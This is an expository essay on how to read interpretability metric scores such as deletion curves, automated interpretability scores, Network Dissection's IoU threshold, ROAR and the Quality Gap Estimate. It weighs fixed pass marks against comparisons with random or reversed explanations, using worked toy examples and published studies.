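# Should Interpretability Metrics Be Scored Against Random Baselines or Absolute Standards?

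## What interpretability metrics measure and how a score can be read

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained model gets from its inputs to its outputs. A neural network stores what it has learned in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can tell how it works just by reading those numbers. Researchers therefore build explanations, such as a heat map over a photograph, a sentence about what one part of the network responds to, or a diagram of the parts that carry out a task. An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, so researchers use interpretability metrics to score how well it fits the model.

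The raw score alone, say 7.3 or 0.84, does not show whether the explanation is good. It has to be compared with something, and researchers disagree about what. Some use a fixed standard, a pass mark or target set without reference to how other explanations score. Others compare the score with those of alternative explanations, often random ones. A third group places it on a scale between the worst and best possible scores.

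### The things that get scored

Most of the literature on metrics concerns attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a vector that divides credit or blame for one prediction among the input features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. Dozens of methods produce such vectors, and they often disagree. The paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Conflicting explanations cannot all be right, which is one reason to want a metric.

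Feature explanations concern the inside of the model. As a network processes an input it produces activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer. A feature explanation describes, usually in words, what makes one internal unit or direction activate. Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, so much current work uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, the SAE turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$ and rebuilds the original as $\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$. Training minimises

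$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1 ,$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second pushes most entries of $h$ to zero. Each entry of $h$ is a latent, a candidate feature awaiting a description. One description in the collection of Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence."

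Probes and circuits are two further kinds of explanation. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech. If it predicts well, the activations presumably carry that information. A circuit is a subnetwork of the model that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They usually test this claim by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task.

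Many of these metrics aim to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Faithfulness is different from whether people find the explanation sensible. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, for example, a faithful heat map should highlight the water.

### Deletion

The typical faithfulness metric for attributions is deletion, also known as pixel-flipping. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, flipped the pixels of handwritten digits and watched the classifier's prediction change. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure to colour photographs. It starts by ranking the features from the highest attribution to the lowest. The evaluator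 overwrites the top feature with some uninformative value and runs the model again, then does the same with the top two, the top three and so on. If the attribution has found what the model relies on, the output should fall quickly. Samek and colleagues take the average fall,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\bigr],$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the input after $k$ deletions, $f$ is the model's output for the predicted class and $L$ is the number of deletions; they then average over all the test images. In their experiments each deletion covered a square of 9 by 9 pixels, and they stopped after 100 squares, about 16 per cent of the image.

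Other versions plot the output that remains and measure the area under that curve, so a lower score is better. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) computes this area in 100 steps. Both approaches measure the same thing, because the average fall is the starting output minus the average remaining output. Both also use only the order of the features, not the size of their attributions. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) therefore treats an attribution as a permutation of the features, and the best attribution as the permutation with the best score.

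Two toy models show the arithmetic. Each adds up the contributions of three features and outputs 10 on the given input. The features contribute 6, 3 and 1 in model A, and 4, 3 and 3 in model B. The metric is the average drop in output after deleting one, two and three features in ranked order. This is the formula above without its first term, in which no features are deleted.

The correct ranking in A produces drops of 6, 9 and 10, so it scores 25/3, or 8.33. If an attribution method swaps the top two features, the drops become 3, 9 and 10, and the score falls to 7.33. The other four rankings of A score 7.67, 6.00, 5.67 and 5.00. In B, a correct ranking produces drops of 4, 7 and 10 and scores 7.00. Two of B's features tie, so its six rankings produce only three scores, 7.00, 6.67 and 6.33, with two rankings at each.

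### The automated interpretability score

For feature explanations the typical metric is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads texts that activate a latent and writes a description. A judge, which is also a language model, then sees only the description and a fresh batch of texts, and predicts which of them activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, which *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes as

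$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_m=y_m\bigr],$$

with $y_m$ equal to 1 if text $m$ really activates the latent and 0 if not, and $\hat{y}_m$ the judge's prediction.

Paulo and colleagues test each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, so random guessing and always answering "no" both score 0.5 on average. The test in *SAEBench* mixes four activating texts with ten random ones. Random guessing still averages 0.5 there, but always answering "no" scores 10 out of 14, or 0.71, provided none of the random texts happens to activate the latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports a mean score of 0.839 over five runs of that test on a widely used SAE, which is 0.34 above random guessing but only about 0.13 above always answering "no".

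Other ways of scoring a description have different chance levels. In simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the latent activates on each word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) notes that chance is 0 on this measure. A score of 0.5 is therefore above chance in simulation but exactly at chance on a balanced yes-or-no test.

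### Two things called "baseline"

The word "baseline" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to run together.

"Baseline" has two meanings in interpretability research. It can mean the reference input, which is the blank, blurred or average values that replace deleted parts of an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the attribution method Integrated Gradients, uses the word this way and suggests a black image for vision models and a zero embedding vector for text. "Baseline" can also mean the comparison set, the alternatives whose scores an explanation is measured against. Samek and colleagues use "random baseline" this way, for heat maps that order the regions of an image at random. They also overwrite deleted regions with random pixel values, so "random baseline" could refer to either the random ordering or the random pixels in the same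 experiment.

The raw score depends on the reference input, even before it is compared with anything. Suppose model A computes $2x_1+3x_2+x_3$ and the input is $(3,1,1)$. Replacing each feature in turn with zero lowers the output by 6, 3 and 1. If the reference input is instead the average of the data, say $(2,0,0)$, the drops are 2, 3 and 1, and the "flawed" ranking becomes the perfect one. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 attribution methods by deletion on a neural image classifier, using over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking of the methods changed with the reference input. The paper also proves that the winning method changes even for plain linear models, so the complexity of neural networks cannot be the whole cause. The toy models below use zeros as the reference input.

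A comparison set can contain random explanations, the output of rival methods, or explanations that the same method produces for a random model. Random explanations are drawn by chance for the trained model. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) generates them by giving every word an importance picked uniformly between 0 and 1. A random model has the same architecture as the trained one, but some or all of its weights are random. Beating random explanations shows that an explanation does better than luck on the trained model, while beating a random model shows that the score depends on what the trained model has learned.

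### Five readings of one score

Here $s$ is the raw score of an explanation, and $s_1,\dots,s_N$ are the scores in the comparison set. In the toy models, the comparison set contains all six rankings, so $N=6$, and higher scores are better.

The simplest reading is a pass mark $\tau$:

$$\text{accept if } s \ge \tau .$$

Some metrics have a built-in pass mark. One of the six that Chan and colleagues study returns 1 if deleting the most important word changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. In the toy case, a pass mark of 7.2 accepts A's flawed ranking, which scores 7.33, and rejects B's perfect ranking, which scores 7.00. The raw scores are correct, since deleting in the flawed order reduces A's output more, on average, than any order of deletion can reduce B's, but it is a mistake to use them to judge the quality of the two rankings.

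A gap score subtracts the score of one alternative, or the average of several:

$$G = s-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i .$$

The average over all rankings is 6.67 in both models. (For any additive model with output $T$ and $n$ features, the average is $T(n+1)/2n$ when deleting every feature brings the output to zero.) The flawed ranking of A is 0.67 above average and the perfect ranking of B is 0.33 above, so the flawed ranking still comes out ahead. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, point out that the conventional comparison uses a single random explanation, which gives a rough estimate. For the flawed ranking, the gap from one random draw could be anywhere from −1.00 to +2.33. Averaging more draws takes more computation, and they propose subtracting the score of the reversed ranking instead.

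Probing also has a gap score, called selectivity. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a powerful enough probe could memorise its task, so they also trained probes on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. A probe with an accuracy of 0.95 on the real task and 0.90 on the random one would have a selectivity of 0.05.

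The percentile is the share of the comparison set that the explanation outscores:

$$P = \frac{\#\{i : s_i < s\}}{N} .$$

The flawed ranking of A outscores three of the six possible rankings, which puts it at the 50th percentile. The perfect ranking of B outscores four, which puts it at the 67th. That is the highest it can reach, because the six include B's ranking itself and another with the same score. The percentiles now correctly place B's ranking above A's. Eiras-Franco and colleagues make a similar point with two predictions whose explanations have identical raw scores, although one explanation beats most of its alternatives and the other is only average. Scoring every ranking is rarely practical, however. Ten features have 3,628,800 possible rankings, so with more features than that the evaluator has to use a sample.

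A p-value is the probability that chance alone would do at least this well. With every ranking in the set it is

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{N},$$

and with a random sample the usual formula adds 1 to both the count and $N$, so that $p$ is never zero. The flawed ranking has $p=0.50$ and the perfect ranking of B has $p=0.33$. On a full count this is just one minus the percentile, but people use it differently, by holding it to a threshold such as 0.05. In the toy models nothing can pass that threshold. Even the perfect ranking of A has $p=1/6$, because a random guess finds it one time in six.

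Researchers must also choose what kind of chance a p-value refers to. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies an SAE for a protein-structure model, asks a judge to find the one intruder among five stretches of sequence, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20. The p-value therefore compares the judge with random guessing and involves no alternative explanations. The paper counts a latent as interpretable if accuracy is at least 0.5, which random guessing would reach about one time in a thousand in the smallest test, with 24 trials. Requiring only $p<0.05$, which the paper treats as a weaker criterion, would have passed 61 of the 141 latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider use of such tests, in which researchers check findings against explicit alternative hypotheses about what the model computes.

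A scaled score places the raw score between a worst value and a best value:

$$S = \frac{s-s_{\text{worst}}}{s_{\text{best}}-s_{\text{worst}}} .$$

The flawed ranking of A gets $(7.33-5.00)/(8.33-5.00)=0.70$, and the perfect ranking of B gets 1.00. Normalized AOPC applies the same rescaling to deletion. SAE research uses a version called loss recovered, which Karvonen and colleagues define from the language model's prediction error. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from its own activations, and 0 means it does no better than with the activations set to zero. Zeroing is only a conventional floor, so a sufficiently bad reconstruction could score below 0.

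| Reading | A, perfect | A, flawed | B, perfect | B, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 8.33 | 7.33 | 7.00 | 6.33 |
| Pass mark of 7.2 | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Gap to the average | +1.67 | +0.67 | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| Percentile | 83 | 50 | 67 | 0 |
| p-value | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Scaled score | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The percentile and the scaled score both rank B's perfect ranking above A's flawed one, but neither reflects how little the order matters in B. On an output of 10, the scores of the best and worst rankings differ by only 0.67 in B, against 3.33 in A. The gap score does reflect this, because even a perfect ranking of B is barely better than average. Suppose the attribution method swaps the top two features in both models. In A, the swap lowers the raw score by 1.00 and the scaled score to 0.70. In B, it lowers the raw score by only 0.33 but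 the scaled score to 0.50, so anyone who saw only the scaled scores would think the mistake was worse in B.

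## The case for fixed standards

Anyone who wants to act on an explanation needs to know whether it is good enough. Comparing it with other explanations cannot show this, because they may all be bad. Suppose a hospital uses heat maps to check whether a cancer detector relies on a watermark in the X-rays. Maps that find the watermark more often than random maps do may still miss it too often to be useful.

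A comparison set also changes over time. If someone publishes a better attribution method, every older method drops in the ranking, even though its explanations have not changed. With a fixed standard, people can compare scores from different years, provided they use the same metric and test data.

An explanation can also beat chance and still be mostly wrong. If the features that matter make up 8 per cent of the input, a random heat map puts about 8 per cent of its attribution on them. A map that puts 16 per cent there does twice as well as chance, yet 84 per cent of its attribution is on features that don't matter.

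Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue in *XAI-Units* that most metrics give only a rough idea of how an attribution method compares with its competitors, because nobody knows the correct attributions. Researchers have therefore based fixed standards on convention, on test cases with a built-in correct answer, and on the decision that the explanation should support.

### Conventional cut-offs

Network Dissection, a method for labelling the units of image classifiers, has a pass mark of 0.04. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a set of images with labels for more than a thousand visual concepts, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". For each unit they marked the places where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the places that carried each label. The score is the intersection over union,

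$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|},$$

where $M$ is the area in which the unit is strongly active and $L$ is the area with the label, both added up over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

An IoU of 0.04 is a weak match. If $M$ and $L$ are the same size, they share about 8 per cent of their area. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold "surprisingly low" and criticizes Bau and colleagues for not explaining it. Even the best of their example units reach only about 0.30.

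The 0.04 threshold is well above chance. Each unit is active in only 0.5 per cent of places, so one that was active at random would have an average IoU of at most 0.005. Because units are active in so few places, 0.04 is also much harder to reach for some concepts than for others. Every pixel in the dataset has one of eleven colour labels, so the average colour covers about 9 per cent of the pixels, and a unit that was active only on that colour could score no more than about 0.055. A score of 0.04 is therefore close to the highest possible for a common colour but undemanding for a small object.

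Bau and colleagues chose the threshold themselves. They defend it by arguing that a different threshold changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. This justifies using the threshold to compare networks, their main use for it, but not to decide whether a particular unit detects cats. Among the units that people could interpret, human raters accepted the method's label for 37 per cent in the lowest layer and 71 per cent in the highest, compared with 82 and 91 per cent for labels written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the 37 per cent figure to their dataset, which has too few colours and textures to describe the lowest layer. Whether a unit meets the standard therefore depends on the dataset as well as the network.

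Later researchers nevertheless reused the cut-off, for example in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022). *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) warns that small positive overlaps may be due to chance and uses a significance test instead.

A well-known threshold for language models is the score of 0.8 used in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023). GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and scored it by simulation. Most descriptions scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, which OpenAI said meant that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior".

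Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 neuron descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fit each description, and the neuron activated on an average of 64 per cent of those words (the description's precision). They also collected text that did activate the neuron, and an average of 50 per cent of it fit the description (its recall). One neuron described as "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

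The neuron descriptions had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.56. When Huang and colleagues paired the descriptions with random neurons, the score was 0. The descriptions look excellent compared with chance, but anyone who used one to predict what a neuron does would often be wrong. The original scores didn't help distinguish better descriptions from worse ones. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, although all 300 descriptions had original scores in the narrow range above 0.8.

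Huang and colleagues explain how a bad description can score so well. OpenAI scored each neuron's description on ten texts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance of catching the mistake is about 0.5 per cent.

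Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, have since confirmed that the sampling is at fault. They took neurons with a known correct concept and doubled the number of inputs labelled with that concept by adding labels at random. The score should fall, because the description has become too broad. Correlation fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons when inputs were sampled evenly, but for only 60 per cent when half the sample came from the strongest activations. A correlation of 0.8 therefore means different things under the two sampling schemes, and a pass mark set for one cannot be used for the other. Only five of the 18 metrics they studied passed both this test and the opposite one, which removed half the labels. IoU was one of the five, so the weak point of Network Dissection is its threshold of 0.04 rather than its choice of metric.

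A fixed pass mark would not have revealed everything that Huang and colleagues found. They also swapped neurons' activations between two inputs to see whether the model's output changed as the descriptions implied. The effect grows with the number of neurons swapped, so there is no obvious pass mark. They found the problem by comparing against random neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random.

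### Planted ground truth

The correct answer is a better-founded standard, but researchers rarely have it, because a model trained on ordinary data may rely on features nobody has thought of. Some researchers have therefore built cases where they know the answer beforehand.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, altered photographs of birds to control which features a network could use to predict their labels. They took photographs of pairs of similar species and replaced each label with the result of a coin flip, so that nothing about the bird could predict it. They then altered every photograph with a positive label and no others, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or shifting the colours in a stripe, and trained a network on the full set. A network that uses only the birds will be right about half the time,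 so one that is right more than 95 per cent of the time must be using the alteration. About 70 of their 100 networks reached that level.

For these networks they measured the share of attribution that landed in the altered region $F$,

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |a_i|},$$

where $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$ and $D$ is the number of pixels. The region includes every place where the alteration could have appeared, because the absence of a watermark is also a clue. A correct method should score close to 100 per cent however large the region is, while a random heat map scores whatever share of the image the region covers.

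None of the five methods tested consistently came close to 100 per cent. The best was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. On average, it put 69 per cent of its attribution in a region that covered 40 per cent of the image, which is 29 points above chance and 31 points short of the 100 per cent target. According to the MIT News article *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, most methods barely matched chance and some did worse in some cases. The article gives chance as a flat 50 per cent, but in the experiment it varied with the size of the region.

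The same test on text gave even worse results. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network classified over 97 per cent of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using these words. Researchers often read a network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to its representation of the review, as attributions. In this network, the altered words made up 7.9 per cent of the text and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. That beat chance, but more than 91 per cent of the attention was on words that had nothing to do with the label. Much better results were possible, since models that first select a few words and then classify the review from those alone came close to the best possible selection in all but one setting.

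The target of 100 per cent follows from the design of the data, so nobody had to choose it, but it is valid only if the network uses what the researchers planted. Yang (2019) had already built a dataset for this purpose in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could ignore a planted feature in that dataset if the rest of the image predicted the label just as well, a possibility that the coin flips rule out.

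Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AttributionLab* that the assumption can fail. They trained a network on images with informative objects in the centre and at the edge, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge. An attribution that highlighted the centre would therefore have matched the planted answer but misdescribed the network. The test of Zhou and colleagues is less vulnerable to this problem because it requires attribution only to fall inside the region, not to fill it.

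Zhang and colleagues went further and set the network's weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and takes images of coloured patches on a plain background as input. It recognises certain colours, counts the pixels of each and outputs the most common one. Every pixel in a patch therefore matters equally and the background does not matter. They compared attributions with this known answer using the F1 score and failed any method that scored below 0.5.

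Many of the verdicts depended on the method's settings. Integrated Gradients failed with a black reference input and passed with the true background colour, which is almost black. LIME, which groups pixels into patches and estimates the effect of each patch, failed with one way of drawing the patches and passed with two others. One of those two would have failed with a pass mark of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Planting the answer determines what a perfect score is, but someone still has to decide how far below perfect is acceptable, and 0.5 was as much a convention as 0.04 or 0.8.

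Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answer, they could also check other metrics against it. They ranked attribution methods by deletion and by true accuracy, and the rank correlation was 0.61. It fell to 0.47 when they made the network respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as trained networks may do when an evaluator overwrites pixels. For insertion, which adds pixels in ranked order instead of removing them, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.02. A pass mark based on such metrics would be subject to the same errors.

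Researchers have since built more planted tests. Lee and colleagues pair small hand-built networks with matching data. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, such as one feature cancelling another, and the tests exposed a discrepancy in a popular attribution library. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) extends the idea to tracing what a language model knows back to its training documents. Its models learned fictitious facts, so the researchers knew which documents were responsible. Standard methods averaged their scores over whole documents, which diluted the effect of the few words that mattered. When the methods counted only the top-scoring words, the share of correct documents they found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. Researchers have also built synthetic tests for SAEs. For circuits, equivalence tests provide a fixed target by checking whether a circuit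 does the task as well as the whole model.

Some recent benchmarks still have the weakness that Zhang and colleagues identified. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises several benchmarks for tabular data because they define the correct answer without reference to the model. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places geometric shapes on busy backgrounds that do not predict the class, and assumes that the network uses the shapes. Sarpong and Commey describe a safer protocol for text, in which researchers plant a telltale word, verify that the trained model uses it, and only then test whether the attribution ranks it near the top.

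It is harder to say how well planted cases represent natural ones. SHAP's score depended strongly on the type of alteration, and for watermarks it was better when they were more visible, although people most need help with the artefacts they cannot see. Ordinary models also combine many features that each predict the label to some degree. Zhou and colleagues approached this case by keeping each original label with probability $r$ instead of flipping a fair coin. Under the rule that SHAP tries to follow, the planted region of a perfectly accurate network should then receive a share of at least

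$$1.5 - r .$$

At $r = 0.5$ the standard is the old target of 100 per cent. At $r = 0.8$ any share of at least 70 per cent is acceptable, and at $r = 1$, where all the original labels are intact, any share of at least 50 per cent is. The standard becomes less exact as the data become more natural. A method that fails an easy planted test has a real problem, but a pass is weak evidence that it will work on an ordinary model.

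### Targets from the intended use

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from the decision someone has to make. In its example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy, which is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so the best policy is to perform the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above $\epsilon$.

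Let $R_{\varnothing}$ be the best average payoff for a doctor who has to treat all patients alike, and $R_X$ the best average payoff for one who makes perfect use of all the information about each patient. The difference,

$$\Delta = R_X - R_{\varnothing},$$

is what there is to gain from telling patients apart. With hospital records and $\epsilon = 0.5$, Guo and colleagues estimate it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of $R_{\varnothing}$. Had it been close to zero, there would have been little reason to expect any explanation to improve this decision.

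$R_X$ is a ceiling that does not depend on which explanations exist. An attribution method works only from the input and the model's prediction, so a perfect reasoner who already has both learns nothing from it. Explanations can help only because people are not perfect reasoners, and they should be judged by how much closer to the ceiling people get with an explanation than without one. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

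Here whoever sets $\epsilon$ sets the standard, and a hospital with different patients or a different view of unnecessary biopsies will get a different number. That is an advantage for this purpose, because the hospital wants to know whether the explanation is good enough for its own use. The ceiling is still an estimate, and it will be too low if doctors notice things about a patient that the data leave out.

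A target of this kind also concerns decisions rather than faithfulness. An explanation could improve a doctor's choices even if it misdescribes the model, or describe the model faithfully without changing those choices. To turn the target into a pass mark for a faithfulness metric, researchers would need to work out how much harm errors in the explanation would do. They would also need trials with the people who will use the explanations, which Sarpong and Commey note remain rare.

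## The case for scoring against alternative explanations

Applying one pass mark to every input assumes that a given score means the same thing for all of them. The toy models in the first section showed that this assumption can be wrong, because a flawed ranking for one model outscored a perfect ranking for the other. Eiras-Franco and colleagues conclude that people need to know how an explanation compares with all the possible explanations of the same prediction. If it is only average, they can look for a better one, which they would have no reason to do if they saw only the raw score.

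### High scores that chance also earns

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, took a network that correctly classified 76.68 per cent of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They replaced a randomly chosen 90 per cent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour, and accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. If an attribution method had chosen those pixels, the drop would have looked like strong evidence that the method had found the ones that mattered to the network.

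The network had never seen photographs like these, so it may have failed because they looked strange, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues devised ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate the two causes. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, overwrote the top share, trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy. The new network can learn that the overwritten pixels carry no information, so its accuracy should fall only if the overwriting removed useful information. When they instead overwrote 90 per cent of the pixels at random, the retrained network still reached 63.53 per cent accuracy.

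An attribution method passes only if it lowers accuracy more than random removal does. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a modified gradient) did no better than random on any of three image datasets, and mostly did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions for several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Two variants, which average the squared attributions or take their variance, beat random by a wide margin.

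The failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the new network may not use the same features as the original. Suppose the original recognises a bird by its red head, and the tail is red too. A faithful attribution highlights the head, but a network trained on images with the head removed can learn to use the tail instead, without losing accuracy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and try to detect it by testing several levels of removal.

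*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) makes the comparison without retraining. It keeps only the 20 per cent of words with the highest attributions and measures how much of the model's original output survives. It then does the same with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation outscores, which is a percentile estimated from a sample. In the paper's example, a model reads "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". If the explanation beats 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92 per cent. The p-value is then $(1+4)/(1+50)$, or about 0.10, so even that win rate on a single review would miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

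One study tested attention weights and gradients as attributions on seven language models and four English datasets. In 18 of the 56 combinations, the explanations beat random words less than 50 per cent of the time on average. Fourteen of the 18 involved gradients, which tended to favour words such as "a" at the start of a sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rate with a fixed cut-off, this time on the reasoning steps that ten large language models wrote before answering. They used a cut-off of 0.5 for the raw score and 55 per cent for the win rate. The two tests gave different verdicts in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those the raw score passed while the win rate failed. For Llama-70B on a set of commonsense questions, the raw score was 0.95 and the win rate 19 per cent, because removing random steps did about as much damage. Raising the raw-score cut-off would not have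 solved this, because any cut-off high enough to reject 0.95 would also have rejected a case that passed both tests with a raw score of 0.73.

This is the strongest evidence for scoring by comparison, although the win rate has problems too. The 55 per cent cut-off is as much a convention as 0.5. The win rate also depends on how the evaluator removes words. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the win rate of attention in Llama 3.2 was 86.4 per cent when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the unwanted words, but 42.6 per cent when they replaced them with words from other texts.

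### Subtracting the reversed ranking

Comparing an explanation with 50 random ones takes 50 extra rounds of scoring. Eiras-Franco and colleagues wanted a score that is quicker to compute, shows whether an explanation is above average, average or below average, and ranks explanations of the same prediction in the same order as the raw score.

The usual relative score is the gap score with $K$ random explanations as the comparison set, and often with $K=1$. Eiras-Franco and colleagues replace them with a single reversed explanation. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is

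$$\mathrm{QGE}(e) = s(e) - s(e^{\mathrm{inv}}),$$

where $s(e)$ is the raw score of explanation $e$, and $e^{\mathrm{inv}}$ gives the highest attribution to the feature that had the lowest, the second highest to the feature that had the second lowest, and so on. Attributions of 0.1, −0.1, 9.0 and 4.0 become 4.0, 9.0, −0.1 and 0.1. If the reversed ranking scores almost as well as the original, the order hardly matters and the original is nothing special.

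An additive model shows why one reversed ranking can stand in for many random ones. When the evaluator deletes $n$ features one by one, the feature in position $j$ is missing for $n-j+1$ of the $n$ steps. In the reversed ranking it is missing for $j$ steps. The two numbers always add up to $n+1$, so whatever a ranking gains over the average score $\bar{s}$, its reverse loses:

$$s(e)+s(e^{\mathrm{inv}}) = 2\bar{s}, \qquad \mathrm{QGE}(e) = 2\,\bigl(s(e)-\bar{s}\bigr).$$

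For an additive model, QGE is exactly twice the gap between a ranking's score and the average score of all rankings, and computing it requires one extra score. In a real network, features interact, so the symmetry is only approximate.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues used brute force to measure how good the approximation is. They trained networks on two small tables of data, one with ten features and one with nine, and scored every possible ranking of the features for five inputs from each. That is 3,628,800 (10!) rankings per input for the ten-feature table and 362,880 (9!) for the nine-feature table. Their version of deletion keeps the top-ranked features and sets the rest to zero, so higher scores are better.

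They compared rankings by QGE with rankings by raw score using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau averaged 0.70 for the larger table and 0.74 for the smaller. A tau of 0.70 means that 85 per cent of pairs keep their order. Using a single random explanation gave a tau of only about 0.50, and matching QGE took more than six random explanations. On Spearman's correlation, another measure of rank agreement, QGE scored higher than up to four random explanations in one table and up to five in the other.

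The advantage varies with the size of the ranked features and with the metric. On ImageNet, QGE raised tau by 0.11 to 0.15 over a single random explanation when the rankings covered blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they covered individual pixels. On Faithfulness Correlation, the gain was below 0.01. That metric deletes random groups of features and correlates the drops in output with the groups' total attributions. Its scores vary between runs on the same input, so the score of the reversed ranking is too noisy to help.

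The gain was about 0.50 on some metrics for whether an attribution finds the right region of an image, but part of that gain is arithmetic. One of these metrics, AUC, is the probability that a pixel inside the region ranks above a pixel outside it. Reversing the ranking turns an AUC of $a$ into $1-a$, so QGE, the difference between the two, is $2a-1$ and contains the same information as the raw score.

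A separate test measured reliability. A good metric should give similar scores, and rank attribution methods in a similar order, after a slight disturbance to the input or the network, and its results should change after a severe one. Eiras-Franco and colleagues combined these properties into a number between 0 and 1. For pixel-flipping, replacing the single random explanation with QGE raised this number from 0.579 to 0.801 on small images of clothing and from 0.634 to 0.849 on ImageNet. For two metrics that test whether an explanation finds the right region, the number hardly changed, and in one case it fell from 0.594 to 0.568. The gains for pixel-flipping are large, but they are measured against the noisiest alternative and don't show how QGE would compare with the average of ten random explanations.

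### One prediction or many

Choosing the best explanation for a single prediction does not require a relative score. If every candidate is scored against the same comparison set, converting raw scores to percentiles may create ties but cannot reverse the order. Someone with three heat maps for one photograph can therefore take the one with the best raw score. QGE can only do worse at this, because it changes the order of some pairs.

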